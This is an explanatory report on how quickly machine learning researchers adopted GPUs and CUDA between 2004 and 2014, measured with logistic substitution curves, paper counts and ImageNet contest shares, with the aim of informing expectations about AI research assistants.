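# How quickly machine learning researchers adopted GPUs, CUDA, automatic differentiation, PyTorch and cloud compute, and what that suggests about AI research assistants

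## What an adoption lag is and how it is measured

Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from examples, have changed their tools several times since 2004. They moved their computations to a different kind of chip, stopped working out certain formulas by hand, switched from one software library to another, and began renting some of their computing power. They took between about a year and several decades to start using a better tool once it existed, depending on the tool. The question of how long adoption takes has come up again with AI research assistants, language-model systems that do part of a researcher's work, from completing code to carrying out a delegated experiment.

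An adoption lag is the time between two stated events in a tool's spread, such as its release and its use by half of a research community. Lags are difficult to measure mainly because the result depends on which events are chosen. Two people using the same records can report lags of one year and ten years for the same tool if they measure from different starting events or count different things to decide when the lag ended.

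### The tools

A machine learning researcher's tools come in four layers: the hardware, the programming layer used to give it instructions, the framework, and the source of compute (whose machines the researcher uses). Nearly all of these tools are for training neural networks.

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a researcher feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, computes which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition. Nvidia's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* reports that training AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to label photographs, took a million example images and trillions of operations.

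Much of that arithmetic can run at the same time, because most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results. A GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip originally designed to draw images on a screen, suits this work because it performs many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The two GPUs that trained AlexNet had 512 cores each, according to Nvidia (2015), and training still took five to six days.

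CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform for running general computations on its GPUs. A framework is a software library for defining and training neural networks. The researcher describes the network in a few lines, and the library computes the derivatives and passes the arithmetic to the chip. Paszke (2019), which presents the framework PyTorch, lists Caffe, CNTK, TensorFlow and Theano as popular frameworks with a different design, in which the researcher lays out the whole computation before running any of it.

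People often adopt a lower layer without noticing. Berkeley researchers built cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, into Caffe, according to *NVIDIA "Drop-In" Software Simplifies Acceleration of Deep Learning Applications*, an Nvidia press release carried by Zawya. A Caffe user could then depend on CUDA every day and truthfully answer in a survey that she had never written any CUDA code.

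### Five dates

Discussions of how fast a tool spread tend to run together five different dates:

- **Technique known.** Someone has published the idea.
- **Usable tool released.** People other than the inventor can get it and run it.
- **Public demonstration.** Many people in the field see a large benefit, usually in a contest or a test with a clear score.
- **Use by half** of some stated group.
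- **Use by nearly all** of that group, say 90%.

The length of an adoption lag can depend heavily on the starting date. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) studied how American farmers took up hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing specially inbred lines of corn. G.H. Shull suggested the method in 1908, but the seed was far too expensive to produce. In 1918 Donald Jones proposed a double cross that solved this problem. Experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana first distributed their hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. Farmers planted 6% of Iowa's corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940, and Griliches's fitted curve reaches 50% around 1938. The lag to half the acreage was therefore about thirty years measured from Shull's suggestion, twenty from Jones's proposal, or five from the first commercial distribution.

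Graphics processors (GPUs) show the same spread within machine learning. Researchers had run neural networks on them as early as 2004. The public demonstration came in 2012 at ImageNet, a contest to label photographs from 1,000 categories. ImageNet (2012) lists an error rate of 15.3%, with five guesses per picture, for the winning University of Toronto team's best entry and 26.2% for the runner-up's. (The Toronto entry used some extra training data. Without it the team scored 16.4%, still well ahead of the runner-up.) Nvidia counted over 90% of teams using GPUs in the 2014 contest, according to a press release carried by Zawya. Near-complete use among contest teams therefore took ten years from the first experiments and two years from the demonstration. Because the contest is annual, use by half of the teams can only be dated to one or two years after the demonstration.

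Griliches also distinguished a lag in availability from a lag in acceptance. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each growing region, and southern farmers had no satisfactory ones before the middle 1940s, so it made no sense to call those farmers slow to adopt in 1940. He dated availability in each area to the year when hybrids reached 10% of their eventual acreage there. As a check, he used yield tests to find the year when hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties. That year came about two years earlier on average, and the areas fell in nearly the same order. A demonstration can therefore come before a usable product, as with corn, or after years of availability, as with GPUs. A long lag before a usable tool exists has a different cause from a long lag after it.

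### The substitution curve

Once a new tool starts to displace an old one, its share usually follows an S: a slow start, a fast middle, a slow finish. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) describes a large empirical literature that finds this shape consistently. The simplest version is the model that Fisher and Pry published in 1971, which Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, restates. It concerns two technologies that meet the same need. If $f$ is the new one's share of the total, then

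$$\frac{df}{dt} = b\,f\,(1-f).$$

Growth is proportional to the share already won and to the share still left to win. One natural reading is imitation. At the start there are few users to copy and at the end few holdouts to convert, so the change is fastest at one half. The solution of the equation is a straight line in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share divided by the remainder:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = b\,(t - t_h),$$

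where $t_h$ is the date at which the new technology has half. Fisher and Pry defined the takeover time as the time from a 10% share to a 90% share. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and at 90% they are 9 to 1, so the log-odds have to climb from $-\ln 9$ to $+\ln 9$, and

$$T = \frac{2\ln 9}{b} \approx \frac{4.39}{b}.$$

Griliches had used the same curve with an added ceiling, $K$, because in some states part of the land would never be worth planting with hybrids. For Iowa he found a rate of 1.02 per year and a ceiling of 100%, which gives a takeover time of 4.3 years. For Tennessee he found a rate of 0.34 and a ceiling of 80%, which gives a takeover time of nearly 13 years, measured from 10% to 90% of that ceiling.

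Fisher and Pry applied their version to 17 substitutions. By their figures, synthetic rubber needed 58 years to take over from natural rubber, and the basic oxygen furnace needed 10.5 years to take over from the open hearth in steelmaking. The rubber data deviated most from the line because of the wartime effort to promote synthetic rubber. They also projected that plastic would replace metal in cars, with a takeover time of 16 years and a halfway point in 1981, ten years after they were writing, but cars are still mostly metal. Their equation has no ceiling below full replacement, so it can't represent the real substitutions that begin but never finish.

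Suppose, for example, that a new framework appears in 20% of papers in one year and 80% two years later, and the remaining papers use the old one. The odds go from 1:4 to 4:1 and the log-odds from −1.39 to +1.39, a rise of 2.77 in two years. So $b$ is about 1.39 per year, and the takeover time is 4.39 / 1.39, or about 3.2 years.

That number is less reliable than it looks. A straight line passes through any two points, so the fit doesn't test whether the spread was logistic. The result is also sensitive to the first share. The takeover time would be 3.5 years if that share was really 25%, and 2.8 years if it was 15%. The ceiling matters even more. If the new framework will never exceed 85% of papers, the same two points imply only 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. A two-point fit describes how fast a share moved between two dates, in units that allow comparison with other cases.

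Griliches had between 6 and 16 observations per state. For Iowa, the 1935 and 1940 figures alone give a rate of 0.99, close to his 1.02, but he needed the years in between to know that the line was straight. He dropped observations below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling, where a small miscount changes the log-odds a lot. He called the choice of curve somewhat arbitrary and used it as a summary slightly more sophisticated than an average. He also noted that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, though it is approximately so if the parts develop similarly. That condition may not hold when adding up vision, language and robotics researchers.

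The curve also doesn't explain why adoption is fast or slow. Griliches later described time in this work as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share rises because the years pass. To find causes, he compared the slopes of different states and attributed a good part of the differences to how much a farmer stood to gain by switching. Dixon (1980) re-examined the question in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, using later data and other measures of speed.

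### What the share is a share of

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, plotted the percentage of Iowa farmers who had tried hybrid seed and the percentage of acreage planted with it. The percentage of farmers was higher, because almost nobody planted all of his corn with hybrids the first time. Research tools have the same gap. If 60 of 100 researchers use a coding assistant for a tenth of their programming, and all 100 write about the same amount of code, the share of users is 60% and the share of work is 6%. The share of papers is a third measure, in which a laboratory that publishes thirty papers a year counts thirty times as much as a student who publishes one.

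Measuring adoption also requires separating shares from totals. Peterka stresses that the substitution model describes fractions of a market, not its size. Machine learning conferences have grown so quickly that a tool's total can rise while its share falls. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, the number of papers mentioning TensorFlow rose from 116 in 2018 to 125 in 2019, even though TensorFlow was losing a lot of share to PyTorch.

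Those two numbers come from Horace He, then a student at Cornell, who wrote The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019). His method, counting mentions in papers, takes little effort and can cover years when nobody ran a survey. For the trend lines, he sorted papers from the major conferences by whether they mentioned PyTorch or TensorFlow. He left out papers that mentioned both and those with an author at Google or Facebook, the companies behind the two frameworks. By this count, PyTorch had a majority at every major conference in 2019. Gradient Flow's *One simple graphic* reports a full-text search of the preprint server arXiv for the first half of the same year, which found about 1,800 papers mentioning TensorFlow and a comparable number mentioning PyTorch. The first count puts PyTorch well ahead and the second puts it about level, but both are probably right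 about what they cover. The arXiv search includes many papers that never reach a top conference, and it counts a paper twice if it names both frameworks.

Counting mentions has some sources of error whichever papers are chosen. An author can name a framework only to compare against it, or use one without naming it. Papers also come out months after the work, so mentions lag behind actual use.

Code is better evidence. If the program that accompanies a paper imports PyTorch, the researchers almost certainly used it. But many papers come without code, companies keep much of theirs private, and an abandoned repository counts as much as a busy one. A main source for these counts was Papers with Code, a free site that linked papers to their repositories. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, and Facebook, now Meta, bought it the following year. Researchers submitted their own papers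 and links, as Coursera explains, so the records lean towards people who publish code and want others to find it. Meta closed the site in July 2025; *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, from the would-be successor CodeSOTA, gives the date as 24 or 25 July. The archive is still public but has not been updated since. Niels, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, has been building a revival in which AI agents parse the papers and he checks the results. A single series from 2018 to the present will have to combine two methods of counting, so a jump where they meet may not reflect a real change in adoption.

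Contest entries, unlike the other sources, provide a complete, dated list of participants. But contestants are unusual researchers, because they all work on the same task, care about one score, and can read last year's winning method. The rest of the field may adopt what they used in 2014 a few years later, or never. The ImageNet figures on GPUs were also published by Nvidia, which helped produce the adoption it counted by supplying hardware to teams that needed GPUs in the two years before 2015. This hardly weakens a figure above 90%, but some of those teams might not have used GPUs without Nvidia's help.

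Other popularity counts reflect a different population. In the article where He found PyTorch ahead among researchers, he also reported that TensorFlow had gained 13,700 new stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub over 2018 and 2019, against 7,200 for PyTorch, and slightly more new job listings. He took this as a sign that industry still preferred TensorFlow. Anyone judging by stars alone would have wrongly concluded that researchers preferred it too.

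The remaining method is to survey researchers, who can report how much of their work a tool does. Papers and repositories don't record this. But enthusiasts may be more likely to respond, people are poor judges of their own time, and a yes to "Do you use it?" can mean once or every day. For AI research assistants, surveys and the vendors' own logs are often the only sources, because a researcher who had a model write half of an experiment may leave no trace of this in the paper or the code.

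## Neural networks on graphics cards before and just after CUDA, 2004–2009

Researchers first ran neural networks on graphics cards in 2004, eight years before the ImageNet result that persuaded the rest of the field. The method worked, but few others adopted it in the first five years. Nvidia released CUDA about halfway through that period, and the speed-ups reported in papers then rose from around threefold to as much as a hundredfold. Not all of that increase can be credited to CUDA, because the cards also got faster, the networks got larger, and some of the largest speed-ups were measured against slow programs.

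### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

Each node of a neural network computes an inner product, which means multiplying every input by its own weight and adding up the results. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, put the weights of a layer's nodes into the rows of a matrix $W$ and a large number of different inputs into the columns of a matrix $X$. The work of the whole layer then becomes one matrix multiplication,

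$$R = \sigma(WX + B),$$

where $B$ holds a constant for each node and $\sigma$ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. With 30 nodes and 2,048 inputs, $R$ has 61,440 independent entries for the GPU to compute in parallel. A CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose chip that runs most programs, gets through only a few at a time.

In 2004, programmers could reach the GPU only through graphics commands. Oh and Jung therefore stored $W$ and $X$ as textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects, with numbers in place of colours. They had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. A vertex shader, a small program that runs for each corner of a shape, attached texture positions to the corners so that every pixel in between corresponded to one row of $W$ and one column of $X$. A pixel shader, which runs once per pixel and normally works out its colour, computed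 the inner product of that row and column, so the finished picture was the product matrix. Another drawing pass added the constants and applied $\sigma$.

Training was harder to express this way because it involves many sums across pixels, and pixel shaders cannot exchange values with neighbouring pixels. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, multiplied the numbers pixel by pixel and then used a series of further shaders to add up the products. They also had to keep track of four numbers in every pixel, because the hardware stored values in fours. A two-layer network took about twenty shaders, written in instructions close to assembly language.

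Brook, a language that Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford University presented in 2004, removed some of this labour. Programmers used an extended version of C to describe streams of data and the functions to apply to each element. Brook's compiler produced the shaders, so they no longer had to think about rectangles and textures. But Brook ran on the same chips, and the elements of a stream still could not share intermediate results while a function was running.

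### Three papers and few followers

Oh and Jung built a neural network that detected text in images by classifying each pixel as text or not text, using the grey values in an 11-by-11 window around it. It ran about twenty times as fast on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a consumer card, as on the CPU. Creating the textures took almost 90% of the GPU's time, and the arithmetic took the rest. The speedup applied only to running a trained network, since they did no training on the card. They also didn't describe the CPU program, so slow CPU code may account for part of the speedup.

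Steinkraus and colleagues trained neural networks on a graphics card. Simard and Steinkraus worked on handwriting recognition at Microsoft Research, where training could take three weeks or more per language. They warned that using special hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". One of them had been through several such failures with analog chips, reconfigurable chips and parallel computers. Colleagues who didn't own the machine couldn't use the results. Simard and Steinkraus expected graphics cards to avoid these problems because the consumer market paid for them. A high-end card cost $200 to $500, every PC now came with some kind of GPU, and new cards ran old code faster.

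They tested a two-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 1,000 hidden units (the nodes between input and output), an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained it 3.3 times as fast as their basic program did on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Using Intel's library of tuned mathematical routines made training on the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code. At 600 hidden units the two were about equally fast, and at 200 the CPU was faster. An ATI card was more than twice as fast as the Nvidia one, but it stored numbers with only 24 bits, which is too coarse for the tiny weight changes that accumulate during training. Networks trained on it made about twice as many errors.

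A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) at Microsoft described training a convolutional network in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and programming this directly produces many tiny inner products, which computers handle badly. The researchers instead copied each patch of the image into a row of one large matrix, a step they called unrolling, so that each convolutional layer became a matrix multiplication in both running and training the network. On the CPU, unrolling with a standard matrix library made the program 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. Their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original program, or perhaps a third faster than the unrolled CPU version. The GPU version was hard to write because every drawing pass carried a fixed overhead, according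 to OpenGenus' *High Performance CNN for Document Processing*, a summary of the paper. The programmer therefore had to merge as many steps as possible into each shader, and sums still needed several passes.

Other researchers adopted unrolling but not the shader code. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) describes unrolling as a popular method that many implementors followed. By 2010, Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig were calling the shader architecture outdated in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. Steinkraus and colleagues had claimed that their system ran no risk of obsolescence. Graphics cards did keep improving, as they expected, but their way of programming the cards became outdated.

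The small advantage over tuned CPU code largely explains why so few people copied these experiments. A researcher could get most of the speed-up by calling a library from an existing program. To get the rest, she had to learn graphics programming and write new shaders for each new kind of layer. Training neural networks was also unusual. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been out of favour for five years. The organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while submissions on support vector machines, a rival way of classifying data, were more likely to be. In 2005 GPUs apparently offered nothing for the more popular methods. Steinkraus and colleagues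 had considered support vector machines, decision trees, boosting and other methods for the GPU, and rejected them all because they access memory too much.

### What CUDA changed

CUDA has three possible release dates. Nvidia (2006) announced it on 8 November 2006, along with the GeForce 8800 card, and offered the development kit to registered developers. Nvidia (2007) opened a public beta on 16 February 2007. Version 1.0 followed in June 2007, according to the revision history in Nvidia's *CUDA Release Notes* (2007). These dates span seven months, so the choice among them matters little for a change that took years.

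A CUDA programmer writes a function in slightly extended C, and the GPU runs it in thousands of parallel threads. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, explain that the threads are grouped into blocks of up to 512, and that threads in the same block can communicate through a small, fast shared memory. All blocks can also access a much larger but slower memory on the card, and the programmer decides which data to put in each.

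The code in *CUDA Perceptron in 2008*, by Eric Tramel, then a master's student, uses one block of threads to compute the output of each node in a neural network. Each thread multiplies one input by one weight and puts the product in shared memory. Half of the threads then each add a second product to their own, a quarter of the threads add pairs of the resulting sums, and so on until one number is left. On the older cards, summing in rounds like this required running one shader after another.

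Many users could avoid even this much programming. techpartner.news' *Nvidia launches GPU developer toolkit* lists standard matrix routines in the toolkit, so someone whose network was mostly matrix multiplication could call them as she would on a CPU. Nvidia advertised the software as free, and it ran on cards made for games. The Associated Press (2006), in *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips*, gave prices of $599 and $449 for the first two cards, and Nvidia's *CUDA 1.0 Released* added models from the lower 8600 and 8500 series. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia CUDA arriving in June* (2007), John Nickolls, Nvidia's director of architecture, told a conference that graphics processors sat idle in people's PCs most of the time. A student could start on a machine she already owned, without applying for a grant or for time on a shared computer.

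Writing fast code remained difficult. Strigl and colleagues thought CUDA programmers needed no experience of computer graphics but still had to understand the hardware. For example, threads that read neighbouring memory locations in order run much faster than threads that don't. CUDA also worked only on Nvidia's cards, which Strigl and colleagues called probably its biggest drawback. They expected OpenCL, a language meant to work across manufacturers, to solve this.

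Ian Buck, who helped develop CUDA at Nvidia, had worked on one of the earlier experiments. KubeDojo's *The Graphics Hack* lists him as a co-author of both Brook and the 2005 neural network paper, which gives his affiliation as Stanford, with a footnote placing him at Nvidia by then. So at least one of CUDA's developers knew first-hand how awkward it was to train a network with shaders. In seminar slides, Baratault (2008) dated Nvidia's investment in GPU computing to 2004 and mentioned that the company had hired outside experts for it.

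Nvidia was selling CUDA to other users when researchers trained neural networks on GPUs in 2008, so their use of it doesn't show that Nvidia built it for machine learning. The 2006 announcement lists product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses, and quotes customers on electromagnetic simulation and seismic surveys. The press release for the beta adds bioscience and finance. Tramel found no mention of machine learning in an April 2008 article based on interviews with Nvidia's chief scientist.

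### The larger speed-ups of 2009

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, aimed to train deep belief networks with 100 million parameters, far more than the 1.6 to 3.8 million in the four published examples they found. These networks learn the structure of unlabelled data one layer at a time. On an Nvidia GTX 280, a consumer card with 240 cores, a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters took around a day to train, down from several weeks.

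They achieved this partly by minimizing data transfers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that was computation. The rest was spent copying the numbers to and from the card. So they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. Steinkraus and colleagues had done the same in 2005 for the same reason.

Their comparison was fairer than most, because the CPU program used both cores of its chip and a highly optimised matrix library. The speed-up for a single layer still depended heavily on its size:

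| Weights in the layer | CPU time for a million examples | GPU time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

Between the second row and the third, the layer grows about ninefold. The GPU's time grows about 7.5-fold, roughly in step, while the CPU's grows 31-fold. The jump from 16 to 68 therefore comes mostly from the CPU program, which coped badly with very large layers. Someone training a network of the size usual at the time would have gained a factor of perhaps 13 to 16. That is still a large gain, but much less than the 70 in the abstract. (The abstract also exists in another version by Raina and colleagues, which gives 55.)

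The same paper reports a speedup for sparse coding, a method that describes each input as a combination of a few building blocks from a large learned set. The GPU was 5 to 15 times faster than a dual-core CPU, or 5 to 16 times in the other version of the abstract. Here Raina and colleagues had also redesigned the algorithm so that each thread could update one number independently, and they compared it with existing Matlab code for a different algorithm. The speedup therefore reflects both the new algorithm and the GPU.

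Scherer and Behnke, at the University of Bonn, reported the largest speed-up, 95 to 115 times for training convolutional networks. In one of their largest tests, a training step took 34 milliseconds per image on a GeForce GTX 285 and 3,752 on the CPU. But their CPU program used only one thread on a four-core chip. If using all four cores had made it four times as fast, the speed-up would have been 24 to 29 times, and a tuned library would probably have lowered it further.

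Strigl and colleagues compared their CUDA program for training convolutional networks with two CPU programs on the same PC, which cost about €900. The CUDA program was up to 24 times as fast as a plain CPU program, but only about 2 to 8 times as fast as one that used Intel's libraries. For LeNet-5, a well-known digit recogniser, it was 2.2 times as fast as the program using Intel's libraries with the usual 32-by-32-pixel images, and 8.3 times as fast with 104-by-104-pixel images.

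The results are easier to compare when the two kinds of baseline are kept apart:

| Work | Programming method | Speed-up over plain CPU code | Speed-up over tuned CPU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung | Shaders | about 20 (CPU code not described) | – |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 1,000 hidden units | Shaders | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Shaders | 3.1–4.1 | about 1.3 |
| Raina and colleagues, single layers | CUDA | – | 13–73 |
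| Scherer and Behnke | CUDA | 95–115 | – |
| Strigl and colleagues | CUDA | 3–24 | 2–8 |

### How much of the change was due to CUDA

In the CUDA experiments that used tuned CPU code as the baseline, large speedups appeared only with larger networks or larger images. Strigl and colleagues, using CUDA and a 2009 graphics card, measured a speedup of 2.2 times on LeNet-5, a small network. That is not far above the 1.5 times that Steinkraus and colleagues had managed with shaders. The LeNet-5 result is hard to reconcile with the simpler account that shaders gave threefold gains and CUDA gave seventyfold ones. Tramel, who now works at Nvidia, leans towards that account when he contrasts the 2006 result with that of Raina and colleagues.

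Better graphics cards alone could account for a good part of the rise in speed-ups. Steinkraus and colleagues expected their speed-up to grow with every generation of card, since the most recent upgrade had doubled it. The GTX 280 came roughly three generations after their GeForce 6800, and three doublings would have raised the speed-up from 3.3 to about 26 times over the same Pentium 4, with the shader code unchanged. CPUs improved too, so the speed-up over a newer CPU would have been smaller.

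These papers can't fully separate the effect of the new chip from the effect of CUDA, because the two arrived together. Baratault described the chip in the GeForce 8800 as Nvidia's first with built-in features for computing. One of those features was the shared memory that made sums easy, which a shader program could not have used. None of these papers ran the same network on the same card through both shaders and CUDA, which would be the clean test.

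There is better evidence that CUDA let more people use GPUs. The papers discussed here and the related work that Strigl and colleagues list include three neural network papers from 2004 to 2006, by two groups, and five from 2008 to 2010, by five groups. All five later papers used CUDA, and the first two came out in 2008, the year after version 1.0. CUDA may also have widened the range of methods. Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled out support vector machines in 2005, but Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer had them running on GPUs by 2008. The paper counts are tiny and the list is surely incomplete, but they support the same conclusion as the difference in programming effort.

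Tramel's case shows that CUDA was of little use to someone with no reason to train large networks. He had two suitable cards and a CUDA program that ran faster than the CPU version, but he dropped the project. He had no funding, nobody at his university worked on the subject, and he had no dataset large enough to make the speed useful. One of his professors told him the field was dead. This is one person's recollection, written long afterwards, but it agrees with what Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 and with the small networks that Raina and colleagues found in the literature.

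This evidence suggests that CUDA affected who could train a network on a GPU more than how much they gained by it. It was probably necessary for wide adoption, since few machine learning researchers would have learned to write shaders. But it was clearly not enough, because the software was free and ran on ordinary gaming cards from 2007, yet GPU training was not widely accepted until AlexNet five years later. In the meantime, training on a GPU kept getting easier. Strigl and colleagues published their source code, and Raina and colleagues promised to publish theirs, so that other researchers could train on a GPU without writing any CUDA themselves. Users of the Theano library could soon do the same.

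## How GPU training became standard, 2010–2014

In 2010 only a few laboratories trained neural networks on GPUs, but by 2014 nearly every team in ImageNet, the main image recognition contest, did. Most of that change happened between the 2012 and 2013 contests. The best figures come from Nvidia, and they largely reflect the spread of convolutional networks, because teams that adopted these networks nearly always adopted GPUs too.

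### Records before AlexNet

The papers of 2004 to 2009 mostly reported speedups. From 2010, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, used that speed to set accuracy records, beginning with handwritten digits. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) then presented a GPU program for convolutional networks that let the user change the network's design freely. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* describes earlier GPU programs, such as those of Chellapilla and colleagues and of Strigl and colleagues, as less flexible because their code fixed much of the network's design. Those programs also couldn't update the weights after every image.

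The IDSIA program achieved the best published error rates on three standard tests: 0.35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 2.53% on NORB (pictures of toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). A second IDSIA paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reported that GPUs trained large networks more than 50 times faster than CPUs. That figure probably depends on how well the CPU program was written, as the 2009 speed-ups did, but the paper's accuracy result does not. Several plain networks with their outputs combined beat every published method on MNIST, including some with specialised designs and elaborate preliminary training.

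The group also won a public contest in 2011, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Milakov, in *Deep Learning with GPUs*, a set of slides by an Nvidia engineer, lists the leading results:

| Entry | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | Convolutional networks, trained on GPUs | 0.56% |
| Human performance | – | 1.16% |
| New York University | Convolutional networks | 1.69% |
| CAOR | Random forests | 3.86% |

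IDSIA made a third as many errors as the next best network and half as many as people. This result came a year before AlexNet, but it apparently didn't convince the field. Part of the reason may be that the runner-up also used convolutional networks, so researchers who preferred other methods could conclude that these networks were particularly suited to traffic signs. The pictures in such work were also small. Le and colleagues at Google described 32 by 32 pixels as typical for neural networks at the time. Most computer vision researchers wanted to recognise ordinary objects in ordinary photographs, and nobody had yet shown them that a network could do that better than their own methods.

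### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto demonstrated the value of GPU training at the 2012 ImageNet competition. Their network had 60 million weights and 650,000 nodes, with five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every node connects to every node in the previous layer. They trained it on two GTX 580s, consumer GPUs with 3 GB of memory each, in five to six days. Hardware a tenth as fast would have taken almost two months per run, and a design like this takes many runs to get right.

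Toronto's error rate was 15.3%. Five other teams entered the classification task, and their best entries had error rates from 26.2% for the runner-up to 34.5%. The 2011 winner's error rate was 25.8%, so without Toronto's entry the best result in 2012 would have been no better than the year before, though the two years aren't strictly comparable because the organisers had changed some of the object categories. Most of the other teams were refining the same approach. They summarised the local patterns in each image as a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and trained a simple linear classifier on those lists.

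That approach gave them little reason to buy a GPU. A team from Jena entered a side contest on dog breeds the same year. It reported in ImageNet's results that it had trained a linear classifier on 20,500 images in under four hours, using 70 GB of ordinary memory. Of the seven teams, only Toronto mentioned GPUs in its description.

### Nvidia's count

According to Milakov, 15% of ImageNet teams used GPUs in 2012, 83% in 2013 and 95% in 2014. He labels no share for 2010 or 2011. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the contest organisers' own account of the methods, counts 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, so the percentages for those years can be converted into approximate numbers of teams.

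| Contest | Teams | Share using GPUs (Nvidia) | Teams this implies | Organisers on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7, with the dog-breed task | 15% | 1 | Toronto only |
| 2013 | 24 | 83% | 20 | "vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | 36 | 95% | 34 | "almost all teams" |

The first two shares give a takeover time. The log-odds rise in one year by

$$\ln\frac{0.83}{0.17}-\ln\frac{0.15}{0.85} = 1.59-(-1.73) = 3.32,$$

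so $b$ is 3.32 per year and the time from 10% to 90% is 4.39 / 3.32, or about 1.3 years. Iowa's farmers, the fastest adopters in Griliches's data, needed 4.3 years for hybrid corn. The contest teams passed one half within a year of AlexNet, at about the midpoint between the two contests if the curve holds.

The 1.3-year takeover time has a wide margin of error because only one team reported using a GPU in 2012. If a second team had used one without reporting it, the takeover time would be about 1.7 years. The 2014 share doesn't fit the trend especially well either. At the same rate, GPU use would have reached 99% that year instead of 95%, and the rise from 83% to 95% alone implies a takeover time of 3.2 years. But the gap between 95% and 99% is about two teams out of 36, too few to show a slowdown.

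### How far to trust the count

Milakov's slide doesn't show how Nvidia identified the users. The organisers' account is a useful check because they had no stake in the hardware figure. They used "vast majority" and "almost all" to describe the use of convolutional networks, so their account agrees with Nvidia's numbers if nearly everyone trained these networks on GPUs.

Nvidia's figure of 83% for 2013 looks right to within two or three teams, based on the teams' own descriptions. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists entries from 24 teams, and about 20 of them appear to have used a neural network. Among the exceptions, a University of Tokyo team used Fisher vectors and linear classifiers, and another team combined 15 hand-designed features. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, used CUDA to speed up a detector built from hand-designed parts, so it would count as a GPU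 user without a neural network.

Two discrepancies suggest that Nvidia didn't count very carefully. Russakovsky and colleagues record that the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on a GPU for the 2011 contest. Only four teams entered that year, so at least 25% used GPUs, more than the 15% for 2012. If the series included 2011, the curve would no longer be smooth, though this again depends on one team.

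The other discrepancy concerns Google, whose GoogLeNet won the 2014 classification task. Nvidia stated in 2015 that Google had trained this network within a week on a small number of high-end GPUs. But *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al.), the paper on GoogLeNet, says the network was trained only on CPUs, and gives a rough estimate that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it. Nvidia seems to have mistaken the estimate for a report. If it also counted Google among the teams using GPUs, the 2014 share should be one team lower, or about 92%. This hardly changes the picture of GPU use, but the most successful entry of 2014 was one of the few that didn't use GPUs.

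A more serious limitation is that different people entered each year. Twenty of the 24 teams in 2013 had not taken part in 2012, so most of the jump from 15% to 83% came from newcomers, who had no working contest system to replace. Of the six groups that had competed without a neural network in 2012, three came back. Oxford combined a convolutional network with its older method, Amsterdam also used one, and Tokyo kept using Fisher vectors. Tokyo's 2014 entry cites R-CNN, a detector based on convolutional networks, so that laboratory probably took two years to change. The takeover time of 1.3 years describes how quickly the mix of contestants changed. Established laboratories could easily take longer to switch, but three returning groups are too few to measure how long.

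Nvidia's supply of hardware to contest teams may have slightly raised the share that used GPUs. But the cost of a GPU was probably not what kept people out, since a gaming card was enough to train a competitive entry, given time. In 2013, teams from IBM and from the company Clarifai each reported training a network in ten days on a single GPU, and a team from Beijing needed a week. Clarifai won the classification task by averaging several such networks. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, came within two percentage points of its result.

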